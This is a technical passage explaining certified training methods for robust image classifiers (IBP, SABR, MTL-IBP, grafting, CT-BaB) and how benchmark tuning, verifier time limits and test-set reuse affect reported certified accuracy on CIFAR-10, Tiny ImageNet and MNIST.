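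This condition severely limits what the network can compute. In a network with d inputs and d scores, each of the d² input-score pairs has a sign that shows whether the input raises or lowers the score. If no weight is zero, the designer can choose only 2d − 1 of these signs freely. With d = 10, that is 19 out of 100. Mao and colleagues offer this restriction as an explanation for the lower ordinary accuracy of networks trained with IBP.

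Tightness is very low at the start of training. For a linear network with random normal weights and one hidden layer of 500 neurons, it is about 0.056. With six layers of weights and at least 500 neurons in each hidden layer, it is at most 0.056³, or about 0.0002. Smaller initial weights do not help, because both radii shrink by the same factor.

For a ReLU network, Mao and colleagues fix each neuron's on/off state at a given image and measure the tightness of the resulting linear network. This method ignores unstable neurons, but on a small MNIST network its result was within 0.5% of the exact tightness for ε up to 0.05. The next table shows the effect of training on a four-layer network for CIFAR-10. SABR, explained below, applies IBP to only part of each region. IBP-R mainly uses attacks and adds a weak penalty based on interval bounds.

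| Training | ε | Tightness | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 2/255 | 0.001 | 81.2% | not reported |
| IBP-R | 2/255 | 0.033 | 78.2% | 62.0% |
| SABR | 2/255 | 0.182 | 75.6% | 57.7% |
| IBP | 2/255 | 0.803 | 63.0% | 51.3% |
| PGD | 8/255 | 0.007 | 69.3% | not reported |
| IBP-R | 8/255 | 0.124 | 51.4% | 27.9% |
| SABR | 8/255 | 0.950 | 48.2% | 31.2% |
| IBP | 8/255 | 0.977 | 42.2% | 31.0% |

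IBP training made the bounds hundreds of times tighter than PGD training did. But at ε = 2/255, IBP-R had the highest certified accuracy even though its tightness was only 0.033 and other networks had tighter bounds. A complete verifier can make up for loose intervals when the region is small. At ε = 8/255, the networks with tighter bounds did better. The accuracy figures for IBP-R come from earlier work, so differences in training and verification may explain part of its lead.

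Tightness also helps explain why certified training works better with wide networks than with deep ones. Mao and colleagues trained networks with 3 to 13 layers using IBP at ε = 2/255. The share of training images that IBP certified peaked at seven layers and then fell. Tightness dropped quickly up to seven layers and rose again beyond that, which suggests that deeper networks needed stronger restrictions on their weights to keep the bounds usable. Making a seven-layer network up to 16 times as wide kept improving the result, though by less each time. Doubling the width usually helped on test images too, but with IBP at ε = 8/255 certified accuracy fell slightly, from 34.17% to 33.98%.

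Width matters partly because IBP's bounds are loose for networks with narrow layers. Suppose a linear network projects a very large number of inputs onto 100 randomly oriented directions and then expands them again. The exact radius of each output is about 8 times the input radius, but IBP gives about 64 times. If the middle layer is as wide as the input, the network can copy each value, and IBP adds no error.

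### Easing the pressure with SABR and MTL-IBP

If the bounds don't need to be very tight, training can constrain the network less and keep more accuracy. SABR does this by bounding a smaller region. It runs an attack, places a small box of radius λε around the attacked image, and moves the box just far enough to fit inside the perturbation region. It then computes the IBP loss on that box alone. This loss equals the adversarial loss at λ = 0 and the full IBP loss at λ = 1.

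In the original two-neuron example, x lies between −1 and 1 and the full IBP bound is −0.4, which gives a loss of 0.91. Suppose the attack returns x = −1 and λ = 0.25. The small box then runs from −1 to −0.5, where both neurons output 0, so the bound is 0.1 and the loss is only 0.64. SABR therefore puts much less pressure on the weights to change.

Mao and colleagues found that the size of the small box, λε, affects tightness much more than ε itself does. In one CIFAR-10 experiment at ε = 2/255, reducing λ from 1 to 0.4 lowered tightness to about 0.5 and raised ordinary and certified accuracy.

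MTL-IBP bounds the whole region but gives the result less weight. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, define its loss as

α × (certified loss from IBP) + (1 − α) × (adversarial loss).

Gowal and colleagues use a similar mixture, but with the ordinary loss instead of the adversarial one and with mixing weights that change during training, whereas MTL-IBP keeps α fixed. On CIFAR-10, the best trade-offs between accuracy and robustness came with α between 0.001 and 0.01 at ε = 2/255, and around 0.5 at ε = 8/255. Branch and bound can close a larger gap when the region is small, so training doesn't have to tighten the bounds as much.

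A low value of either loss does not certify robustness. SABR computes its loss over a small box, and there may be a counterexample outside it. With MTL-IBP, an image could have an adversarial loss of 0.1 and a certified loss of 20. If α = 0.01, the total is about 0.3, well below ln 2, even though the certified loss is too high to prove robustness. A sound verifier must still check the trained network over the whole region.

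Accurately estimating the worst-case loss may not be what makes these methods work, although SABR was designed to do so more accurately. De Palma and colleagues estimated this loss on held-out CIFAR-10 images by running branch and bound for 15 seconds per rival class, then compared the estimate with the training losses of SABR, MTL-IBP and a third mixture. The networks with the best overall results were not always those whose training loss was closest to the estimate. The training losses that gave the best results were, on average, above the estimate at ε = 2/255 and below it at ε = 8/255. They conclude that being able to adjust a loss smoothly between the adversarial and certified extremes matters more than accuracy. The three methods gave similar results once tuned, which fits this view.

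### Learning from an adversarially trained network

An adversarially trained network can help to train a certifiable one even if its own robustness is hard to prove. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, use such a network as a teacher. Distillation means training one network, the student, to match another's output probabilities. Their method, AD-CERT, minimises

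(1 − α) × (mismatch with the teacher) + α × (certified loss from IBP).

The mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the teacher's probabilities on the original image and the student's on an attacked version of it. This divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are equal.

The teacher's probabilities give the student a finite target. If the teacher assigns 0.8 to "eight" and 0.1 to "two", the student matches it when its score for "eight" is ln(0.8/0.1), or about 2.1, above its score for "two". An ordinary adversarial loss has no finite target because it keeps falling as this difference grows. Melis and colleagues suggest that a finite target makes the loss smoother, but they do not test this separately.

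On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, the teacher classified 88.7% of the unaltered test images correctly and 72.4% under a strong set of attacks. The student's figures were 79.2% and 68.4%, and α,β-CROWN proved it robust on 65.1% of the images. Melis and colleagues estimated the teacher's certified accuracy at about zero because the verifier could not prove it robust on any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. Ten images are too few for a precise estimate, but the difference in certified accuracy is clearly large.

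The teacher and student have the same architecture, so the student's certifiability comes from its weights. Distillation alone does not make a student certifiable. When Melis and colleagues reduced α too far on another dataset, certified accuracy fell sharply even though accuracy under attack kept rising.

The form of distillation also matters. With the same teacher and verifier, a student trained to match the teacher's internal features instead of its output probabilities reached a certified accuracy of 59.8% at ε = 2/255, compared with 65.2% for AD-CERT. The feature-based student had higher ordinary accuracy, 81.0% against 79.2%. The comparison may favour AD-CERT because both methods used settings chosen for it.

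### Reducing the error from unstable neurons

Training can also target the neurons that cause the relaxation error. In 2018 Xiao and colleagues added a penalty, the ReLU stability loss, that pushes unstable neurons towards being always on or always off, which leaves exact solvers fewer cases to check. As Gowal and colleagues point out, the penalty gives no useful measure of certified accuracy during training, so researchers have to run a verifier afterwards to find it.

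Linearity grafting removes unstable neurons by replacing their ReLUs with linear functions, γz + ω, where training can adjust γ and ω. A verifier doesn't need to relax or split a linear function. Unlike the rewrites discussed earlier, this changes what the network computes, so the network needs some further training to repair the damage. Replacing every ReLU would leave a linear classifier, which is trivial to verify but too simple for most image tasks.

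The original 2022 method chose neurons that were often unstable but seemed unimportant to the network's output. Han and Kim also look for neurons likely to cause large errors. They score each neuron by the width of its input bounds times the size of its largest relevant outgoing weight, and graft mainly the high-scoring ones. They start from an adversarially trained network and continue adversarial training after grafting, without a certified loss. The table shows the results for the CIFAR-10 network described at the start of this section.

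| Method | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Unstable neurons | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training only | 86.8% | 1.5% | 17.8% | 122 s |
| Original grafting | 77.7% | 35.3% | 6.0% | 135 s |
| Original grafting with ReLU stability loss | 77.0% | 41.3% | 6.1% | 104 s |
| Han and Kim's grafting | 74.3% | 46.2% | 5.6% | 65 s |
| Han and Kim's grafting with slope loss | 69.4% | 50.6% | 2.9% | 27 s |

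Han and Kim's slope loss, their alternative to the ReLU stability loss, pushes the slope of each neuron's upper line towards 0, the slope for a neuron that is always off, or 1, the slope for one that is always on. The two rows with an extra loss also include other changes that make the weights sparser, so the table does not isolate the effect of either loss. With the ReLU stability loss and these changes, verification was 23% faster than with the original grafting alone, though the share of unstable neurons hardly changed.

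Han and Kim's grafting left almost as many unstable neurons as the original method, but certified accuracy was 11 percentage points higher. This suggests that the size of the errors matters as well as the number of unstable neurons. However, their scoring rule may not explain the improvement. On a smaller network, grafting the highest-scoring neurons gave a certified accuracy of 52.0%, and grafting the lowest-scoring ones gave 51.7%, a difference of three images out of 1,000.

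Training that makes more neurons stable can still lower certified accuracy, as results on MNIST show. With the slope loss, only 0.25% of the neurons were unstable, compared with 5.05% for the original grafting with the ReLU stability loss. But certified accuracy was 81.8% instead of 95.3%, mainly because the network was less robust. It correctly classified only 86.7% of the images under a PGD attack, compared with 97.7%.

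### Splitting the region during training

The methods above bound each training region, or part of it, in one piece. If the verifier will later split the region, training can split it too. In the two-neuron example, splitting the range at x = 0 raised the IBP bound from −0.4 to 0.1. A loss computed on the halves therefore constrains the weights less, and the bounds still prove the network robust.

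*Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (2024) applies this idea to neural networks that control physical systems. Its method, CT-BaB, aims to prove that a system will settle at a target state. The proof usually relies on a Lyapunov function, which is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and decreases at each step the system takes. The verifier must show this decrease for every state in a region, which can be much larger than the region checked around an image.

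CT-BaB computes certified bounds on parts of the region and splits the region further as training proceeds. Li and colleagues explain that α,β-CROWN's linear bounds are differentiable, so training can use their gradients to adjust the controller. The parts created during training also guide the final verification. In the reported experiments, CT-BaB made that verification much faster and proved stability over a much larger set of starting states than earlier methods.

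The final verification can still fail, in which case more training on the bounds may help. A large number of inputs is harder to overcome, as it is for any verifier that splits the input region. Verifiers for image classifiers already split on the network's internal activations, and the CT-BaB paper suggests that doing so during training might extend the method to systems with more inputs.

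## How well does certified training work, and what does it cost?

Certified training produces networks that a verifier can prove robust on many images, but they misclassify more unaltered images than ordinarily trained networks do. Ordinary training can exceed 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10. One of the strongest certifiably trained networks for ε = 2/255, from a 2026 competition benchmark, classifies 83.5% of the unaltered test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved it robust on 66.0%. For ε = 8/255, a network from the same benchmark classifies only 57.2% correctly and was proved robust on 35.5%.

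Accuracy is lower on harder datasets. On a version of ImageNet with 1,000 classes and images shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels, De Palma and colleagues' best network had 22.7% ordinary accuracy and 13.3% certified accuracy at ε = 1/255.

### Why one pair of numbers is not enough

Most certified training methods have a setting that trades ordinary accuracy for certified accuracy, such as the weight α in MTL-IBP. A published result therefore reflects one choice of setting, and that choice can decide which method seems better. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, for example, one SABR network has higher ordinary accuracy than one MTL-IBP network (81.96% versus 79.87%) but lower certified accuracy (64.11% versus 64.54%).

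Researchers have not agreed on which point to choose. According to Kaulen and colleagues, De Palma's team tuned for the sum of the two accuracies, while most papers do not report the tuning objective. Mao, Balauca and Vechev had earlier attempted a fair comparison in CTBench, a benchmark they published in 2025. They implemented the methods consistently and tuned each with a grid search of up to 250 evaluations, which raised many certified accuracies. But they tuned for certified accuracy alone, which sometimes markedly lowered ordinary accuracy.

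Kaulen and colleagues instead compare whole curves, known as Pareto fronts. A network is on the front if no other network in the comparison beats it on one of the two accuracies without doing worse on the other.

An automated search for the fronts ran three times for each method, with 100 trials per run, or 300 trials per benchmark. Each trial trained the same seven-layer convolutional architecture, CNN7, with different settings. The search used the results so far to predict which settings would extend the front most. It could change 14 settings for MTL-IBP, including the learning rate, the training ε and the strength of the attack. It ignored networks below minimum accuracies, which at ε = 2/255 were 60% for ordinary accuracy and 40% for certified accuracy.

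Kaulen and colleagues estimated certified accuracy during the search with IBP, CROWN-IBP and CROWN, because running a complete verifier on every trial would have taken too long. They then removed near-duplicates and ran α,β-CROWN on the finalists, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

### Results by dataset

The table gives the two ends of each method's front. Each cell shows ordinary accuracy, then certified accuracy, in per cent. Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes and 64 × 64 pixel images.

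| Benchmark | Training | Network with highest ordinary accuracy | Network with highest certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | IBP | 75.26 / 54.29 | 69.18 / 55.99 |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | CROWN-IBP | 79.49 / 54.13 | 76.33 / 60.94 |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | SABR | 83.10 / 60.03 | 79.90 / 64.49 |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 81.54 / 62.82 | 79.10 / 64.61 |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | IBP | 62.20 / 28.33 | 50.98 / 35.35 |
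| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | CROWN-IBP | 61.43 / 28.72 | 49.73 / 34.78 |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | SABR | 59.12 / 28.68 | 54.93 / 34.96 |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 58.82 / 32.55 | 51.87 / 35.74 |
| Tiny ImageNet, ε = 1/255 | IBP | 34.24 / 20.79 | 31.92 / 21.82 |
| Tiny ImageNet, ε = 1/255 | CROWN-IBP | 32.38 / 20.71 | 30.82 / 22.20 |
| Tiny ImageNet, ε = 1/255 | SABR | 42.27 / 23.13 | 40.61 / 28.86 |
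| Tiny ImageNet, ε = 1/255 | MTL-IBP | 39.80 / 30.45 | 39.75 / 30.67 |

On the two small-ε benchmarks, SABR and MTL-IBP clearly beat the older methods. SABR has the highest ordinary accuracy and MTL-IBP the highest certified accuracy, although MTL-IBP's certified-accuracy lead on CIFAR-10 is only 0.12 percentage points. Kaulen and colleagues treat differences below 0.5 points as insignificant, because 0.5 was the largest standard deviation they found when they trained each method with three random seeds.

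At ε = 8/255, there has been little progress since IBP training appeared in 2018. The best certified accuracy is 35.74% with MTL-IBP and 35.35% with IBP, a difference within the noise. CTBench also found that the methods reach about the same certified accuracy at this ε, but it reported a larger gap in ordinary accuracy, with 54.28% for MTL-IBP and 48.51% for IBP. With better tuning, two networks with almost the same certified accuracy have ordinary accuracies of 54.18% and 50.98%. Above about 59% ordinary accuracy, all the networks on the combined front were trained with IBP or CROWN-IBP.

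This plateau may be specific to training ordinary ReLU networks with interval bounds. De Palma and colleagues list 54.84% ordinary and 40.39% certified accuracy at ε = 8/255 for SortNet, an architecture designed to be robust. SortNet has no advantage over the ReLU networks at ε = 2/255, where its figures are 67.72% and 56.94%.

On MNIST at ε = 0.3, the best certified accuracies of IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP are all around 94%, within about half a percentage point of each other. Kaulen and colleagues suspect that IBP-based training has reached its limit in this setting and advise caution about small claimed improvements.

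### How much of the progress was tuning

Poor tuning had made the older methods look worse than they are. The next table compares CIFAR-10 results at ε = 2/255, again with ordinary accuracy first. "Earlier paper" means the paper that introduced the method, except for IBP, where it means a 2021 paper that improved IBP training.

| Training | Earlier paper | CTBench | Kaulen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
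| IBP | 66.84 / 52.85 | 67.49 / 55.99 | 69.18 / 55.99 |
| CROWN-IBP | 71.52 / 53.97 | 67.60 / 57.11 | 76.33 / 60.94 |
| SABR | 79.24 / 62.84 | 77.86 / 63.61 | 81.96 / 64.11 |
| MTL-IBP | 80.11 / 63.24 | 78.82 / 64.41 | 79.87 / 64.54 |

CROWN-IBP gained the most. It trailed MTL-IBP by 11.2 points in ordinary accuracy and 7.3 in certified accuracy in CTBench, but trails by about 3.5 points in each in the new comparison. Another new CROWN-IBP network matches the 57.11% certified accuracy that CTBench reported for the method, and its ordinary accuracy is ten points higher.

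Much of this gain came from restoring the gradual shift from the ordinary loss to the certified one, which later researchers had dropped as unnecessary. Kaulen and colleagues found that the weight on the ordinary loss was one of the most important settings for both methods, and that IBP often did best with a higher weight than recent work had used.

Retraining networks with published settings in the paper's own library gave results close to the published ones, so the software does not explain the improvement. For MTL-IBP at ε = 2/255, ordinary accuracy was 80.04%, compared with 80.11% in the original paper.

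### Inflation from tuning on the test set

All the new figures above come from networks that Kaulen and colleagues tuned on the same test images they used for the final score. They call this "clearly problematic" but did it to compare their results with earlier work, which commonly does the same. With hundreds of trials, some settings will suit those particular images by luck, and the search keeps those settings.

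To check for this effect, Kaulen and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 searches using a fifth of the training images for tuning and kept the test set for the final score. The fronts were worse for every method at ε = 2/255 and almost everywhere at ε = 8/255. They conclude that earlier evaluations substantially overestimated how well these networks handle new images. However, setting images aside for tuning can leave fewer for training, which may explain part of the drop.

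The inflation probably depends on how much the researchers tune. De Palma and colleagues chose only α on held-out images, then retrained on the full training set. Their MTL-IBP network for ε = 2/255 scored 79.26% and 63.33% on the test set, compared with 80.11% and 63.24% when they tuned on the test set directly. The loss is small, but they had already chosen the other settings using test images. A search over 14 settings can fit the test set far more closely.

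Random seeds add a smaller bias. Each trial trained one network, so a lucky run could put mediocre settings on the front. When Kaulen and colleagues retrained the CIFAR-10 finalists for ε = 2/255 with three seeds each, some were worse on average than others on both accuracies.

### What one pass proves and what needs branch and bound

De Palma and colleagues verified the same MTL-IBP networks in three ways: with IBP alone, with the better of the CROWN and IBP bounds, and with branch and bound for up to 1,800 seconds per image. The table gives percentages of test images.

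| Dataset | ε | Ordinary accuracy | IBP | CROWN or IBP | Branch and bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 98.80 | 92.45 | 92.45 | 93.62 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 80.11 | 0.00 | 51.35 | 63.24 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 53.35 | 34.64 | 34.64 | 35.44 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 1/255 | 37.56 | 0.11 | 23.65 | 26.09 |
| ImageNet, 64 × 64 | 1/255 | 20.15 | 1.41 | 10.87 | 12.13 |

On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, nearly a fifth of the proofs needed branch and bound, and IBP alone proved nothing even though its bounds were part of the training loss. At ε = 8/255, IBP proved almost everything that branch and bound could. Much of this difference comes from the weight on the IBP loss, which was far lower at ε = 2/255.

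A ranking based on single passes can therefore be wrong for small regions. Kaulen and colleagues ran CROWN and an attack on the networks they had retrained with published settings for ε = 2/255.

| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Proved by CROWN | Survived attack | Difference between the last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.35% | 53.21% | 57.50% | 4.29 |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.26% | 53.97% | 57.82% | 3.85 |
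| SABR | 79.66% | 46.29% | 64.06% | 17.77 |
| MTL-IBP | 80.04% | 50.09% | 68.76% | 18.67 |

SABR and MTL-IBP would rank last if certified accuracy were measured with CROWN alone. But no verifier could raise IBP's certified accuracy above 57.50%, because the attack found counterexamples for the other images. The original papers report certified accuracies of about 63% for SABR and MTL-IBP with these settings and a complete verifier.

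This also weakens the search, which used quick bounds to choose the finalists. Among the ten MTL-IBP finalists for ε = 2/255, the rank correlation between certified accuracy under CROWN and under α,β-CROWN was only 0.33, where 1 means identical rankings. At ε = 8/255 it was 0.98. The search may therefore have discarded some small-ε networks that would have done well under branch and bound.

### Networks that the best verifier cannot settle

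Many cases remain undecided even with 1,000 seconds per image. Konstantin Kaulen contributed a benchmark called Challenging Certified Training, which Ladner and colleagues describe, to the 2026 verification competition. It uses six networks trained with MTL-IBP. He ran α,β-CROWN on all 10,000 test images for each network, and 2,994 of the 60,000 problems timed out. The last column below adds the timeouts to the certified accuracy, which gives an upper bound on the share of images that are robust.

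| Dataset and ε | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts | Certified plus timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 35.92% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | CNN7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 30.17% |
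| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 32.36% |

For CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, the standard CNN7 has a certified accuracy almost six points higher than the wide one, but it may not be more robust, because the wide network has more than twice as many timeouts. If both networks were robust on every input that timed out, the wide one would lead by 74.61% to 72.62%.

Subtracting the last column from ordinary accuracy gives the share of images that the network classified correctly but for which α,β-CROWN found a counterexample. This share is almost the same for the standard network (10.92%) and the wide one (10.76%). The difference in their certified accuracy comes from images the verifier could not decide.

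If the same fraction of timeouts were robust in both networks, the wide network would overtake the standard one in robustness only if that fraction exceeded about 74%. A fraction that high is possible, since an earlier search had found no counterexamples for any of these images, but hard cases may have more undiscovered counterexamples than usual. The certified accuracies do show that the standard network is easier to certify with this verifier and time limit.

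A short time limit could distort comparisons between architectures in the same way. In a separate experiment with a 300-second limit, Kaulen and colleagues found that wide networks gave very good trade-offs, but some smaller networks also reached the front. They warn that the limit may have favoured the smaller networks.

The competition used 60 of the problems, ten from each network. α,β-CROWN had solved four of each ten within 100 seconds, solved three in 100 to 1,000 seconds, and timed out on the other three. Time limits in the competition averaged six minutes.

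| Tool | Proved | Counterexamples found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 27 | 11 | 22 |
| Vibecheck | 22 | 11 | 27 |
| NeuralSAT | 16 | 4 | 40 |
| PyRAT | 6 | 10 | 44 |
| SuperSimple | 0 | 11 | 49 |

SuperSimple, which never splits, found as many counterexamples as the winner but proved nothing. This is weak evidence about typical images, because 30% of the selected problems had timed out, compared with 5% of the full set. But it shows that a single optimised bound is not enough to prove the hard cases in these networks.

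### Should training aim for cheap proofs?

Verifying these networks can take far more computation than training them. For MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, Kaulen and colleagues spent 237 hours searching for settings and 1,315 hours verifying the ten finalists, or about 131 hours per network on a high-end graphics processor. IBP networks took about 21 hours each to verify.

The paper argues that researchers should train networks that can be verified quickly, rather than use ever longer time limits to prove a few more images robust, because long limits exclude groups without large computing clusters. Long limits also added little to the comparison. On CIFAR-10, cutting the limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds left nearly the same networks on the fronts and reduced verification time from 1,311 to 208 hours for MTL-IBP and from 1,585 to 227 hours for SABR. The paper describes this as a saving of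 more than ten times, but the totals show a reduction of six to seven times. Tiny ImageNet needed a limit of about 250 seconds.

According to the benchmark's description, better certified training is also of limited value if nobody can prove the guarantees with a reasonable amount of computation.

De Palma and colleagues argue for stronger verifiers. In their view, the best training setting makes robustness just easy enough for the chosen verifier to prove and otherwise preserves ordinary accuracy. A less precise verifier requires more weight on the certified loss, which usually lowers ordinary accuracy. For the retrained networks above, if CROWN were the only verifier available, choosing IBP training over MTL-IBP would raise certified accuracy by 3 points and lower ordinary accuracy by nearly 13.

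The better choice depends on when someone needs the proof. A developer who audits a fixed test set before release can let a verifier run for a week, so it makes sense to favor accuracy and accept slow proofs. A system that must certify each new image before acting on it needs a proof almost immediately. With De Palma's MTL-IBP network for ε = 2/255, such a system could certify about 51% of images like those in the test set, but branch and bound would be too slow to prove the further 12% it can certify. At ε = 8/255 the conflict between accuracy and fast proofs nearly disappears, because one IBP pass already gives almost all the proofs.

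A moderate time limit is a reasonable compromise for research. The experiments with a 100-second limit suggest that a short branch-and-bound run preserves most of the ranking, while a single CROWN pass often does not.

### What a result should report

Since certified accuracy reflects the verifier as well as the network, a fuller report would divide the test images into four groups. For the standard CNN7 at ε = 2/255, they are:

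- 66.04% proved robust
- 6.58% undecided
- 10.92% classified correctly but refuted by a counterexample
- 16.46% misclassified without any change to the image

The first two groups add up to the accuracy under attack, 72.62%. The true robust share lies between 66.04% and 72.62%, so a better verifier could raise the certified share by at most 6.58 percentage points.

These figures mean little without the verifier's name and settings, the time limit and the hardware, because a verifier may get further in 100 seconds on a fast graphics processor than in 1,000 on a slow one. The time limit may also overstate the time spent on an image. De Palma and colleagues allowed 1,800 seconds per image, but on most datasets their verifier could stop much earlier if it judged that a problem was likely to time out. The attack also needs a description, because if it is weak, the upper limit it gives is too high.

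Researchers should also report which images they used for tuning and, where possible, show several points on the trade-off curve. This can sometimes be done with fewer than 300 trials. Kaulen and colleagues took the published MTL-IBP settings and varied only α, using 20 values. The curve was competitive with the one from their full search, although the search did better in places at ε = 2/255. This approach works only if someone has already found good values for the other settings.

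### What a certificate leaves uncovered

A certificate for ε = 2/255 does not cover a change of three brightness steps, even in a single pixel. Moving an object slightly can change the pixels along its edges by much more than that, even though a person would hardly notice. The certificate therefore gives no guarantee for most shifts, rotations, lighting changes or objects that block the view.

Verifiers can handle some of these changes if researchers describe them as a suitable set of inputs. One competition benchmark puts a generative network that slants digits in front of an MNIST classifier, and the verifier checks a small range of the generative network's control values. The proof covers only images that the generative network can produce, which may differ from real slanted handwriting. Another benchmark, MetaRoom, covers camera movements, but only over tiny ranges, such as a hundredth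 of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees.

Text raises a similar problem. In the safeNLP benchmark, the designers generate variations of a sentence, convert them into lists of numbers and find the smallest box that contains them all. A proof covers everything in that box, but a new paraphrase with the same meaning may fall outside it.

Certified accuracy is also measured on a particular set of test images. With 10,000 images, the figure of 66.04% has a standard error of about half a percentage point from sampling alone, and the estimate applies only to new images of the same kind. For a new image without a label, a verifier can prove that small pixel changes will not alter the prediction, but the prediction may still be wrong.
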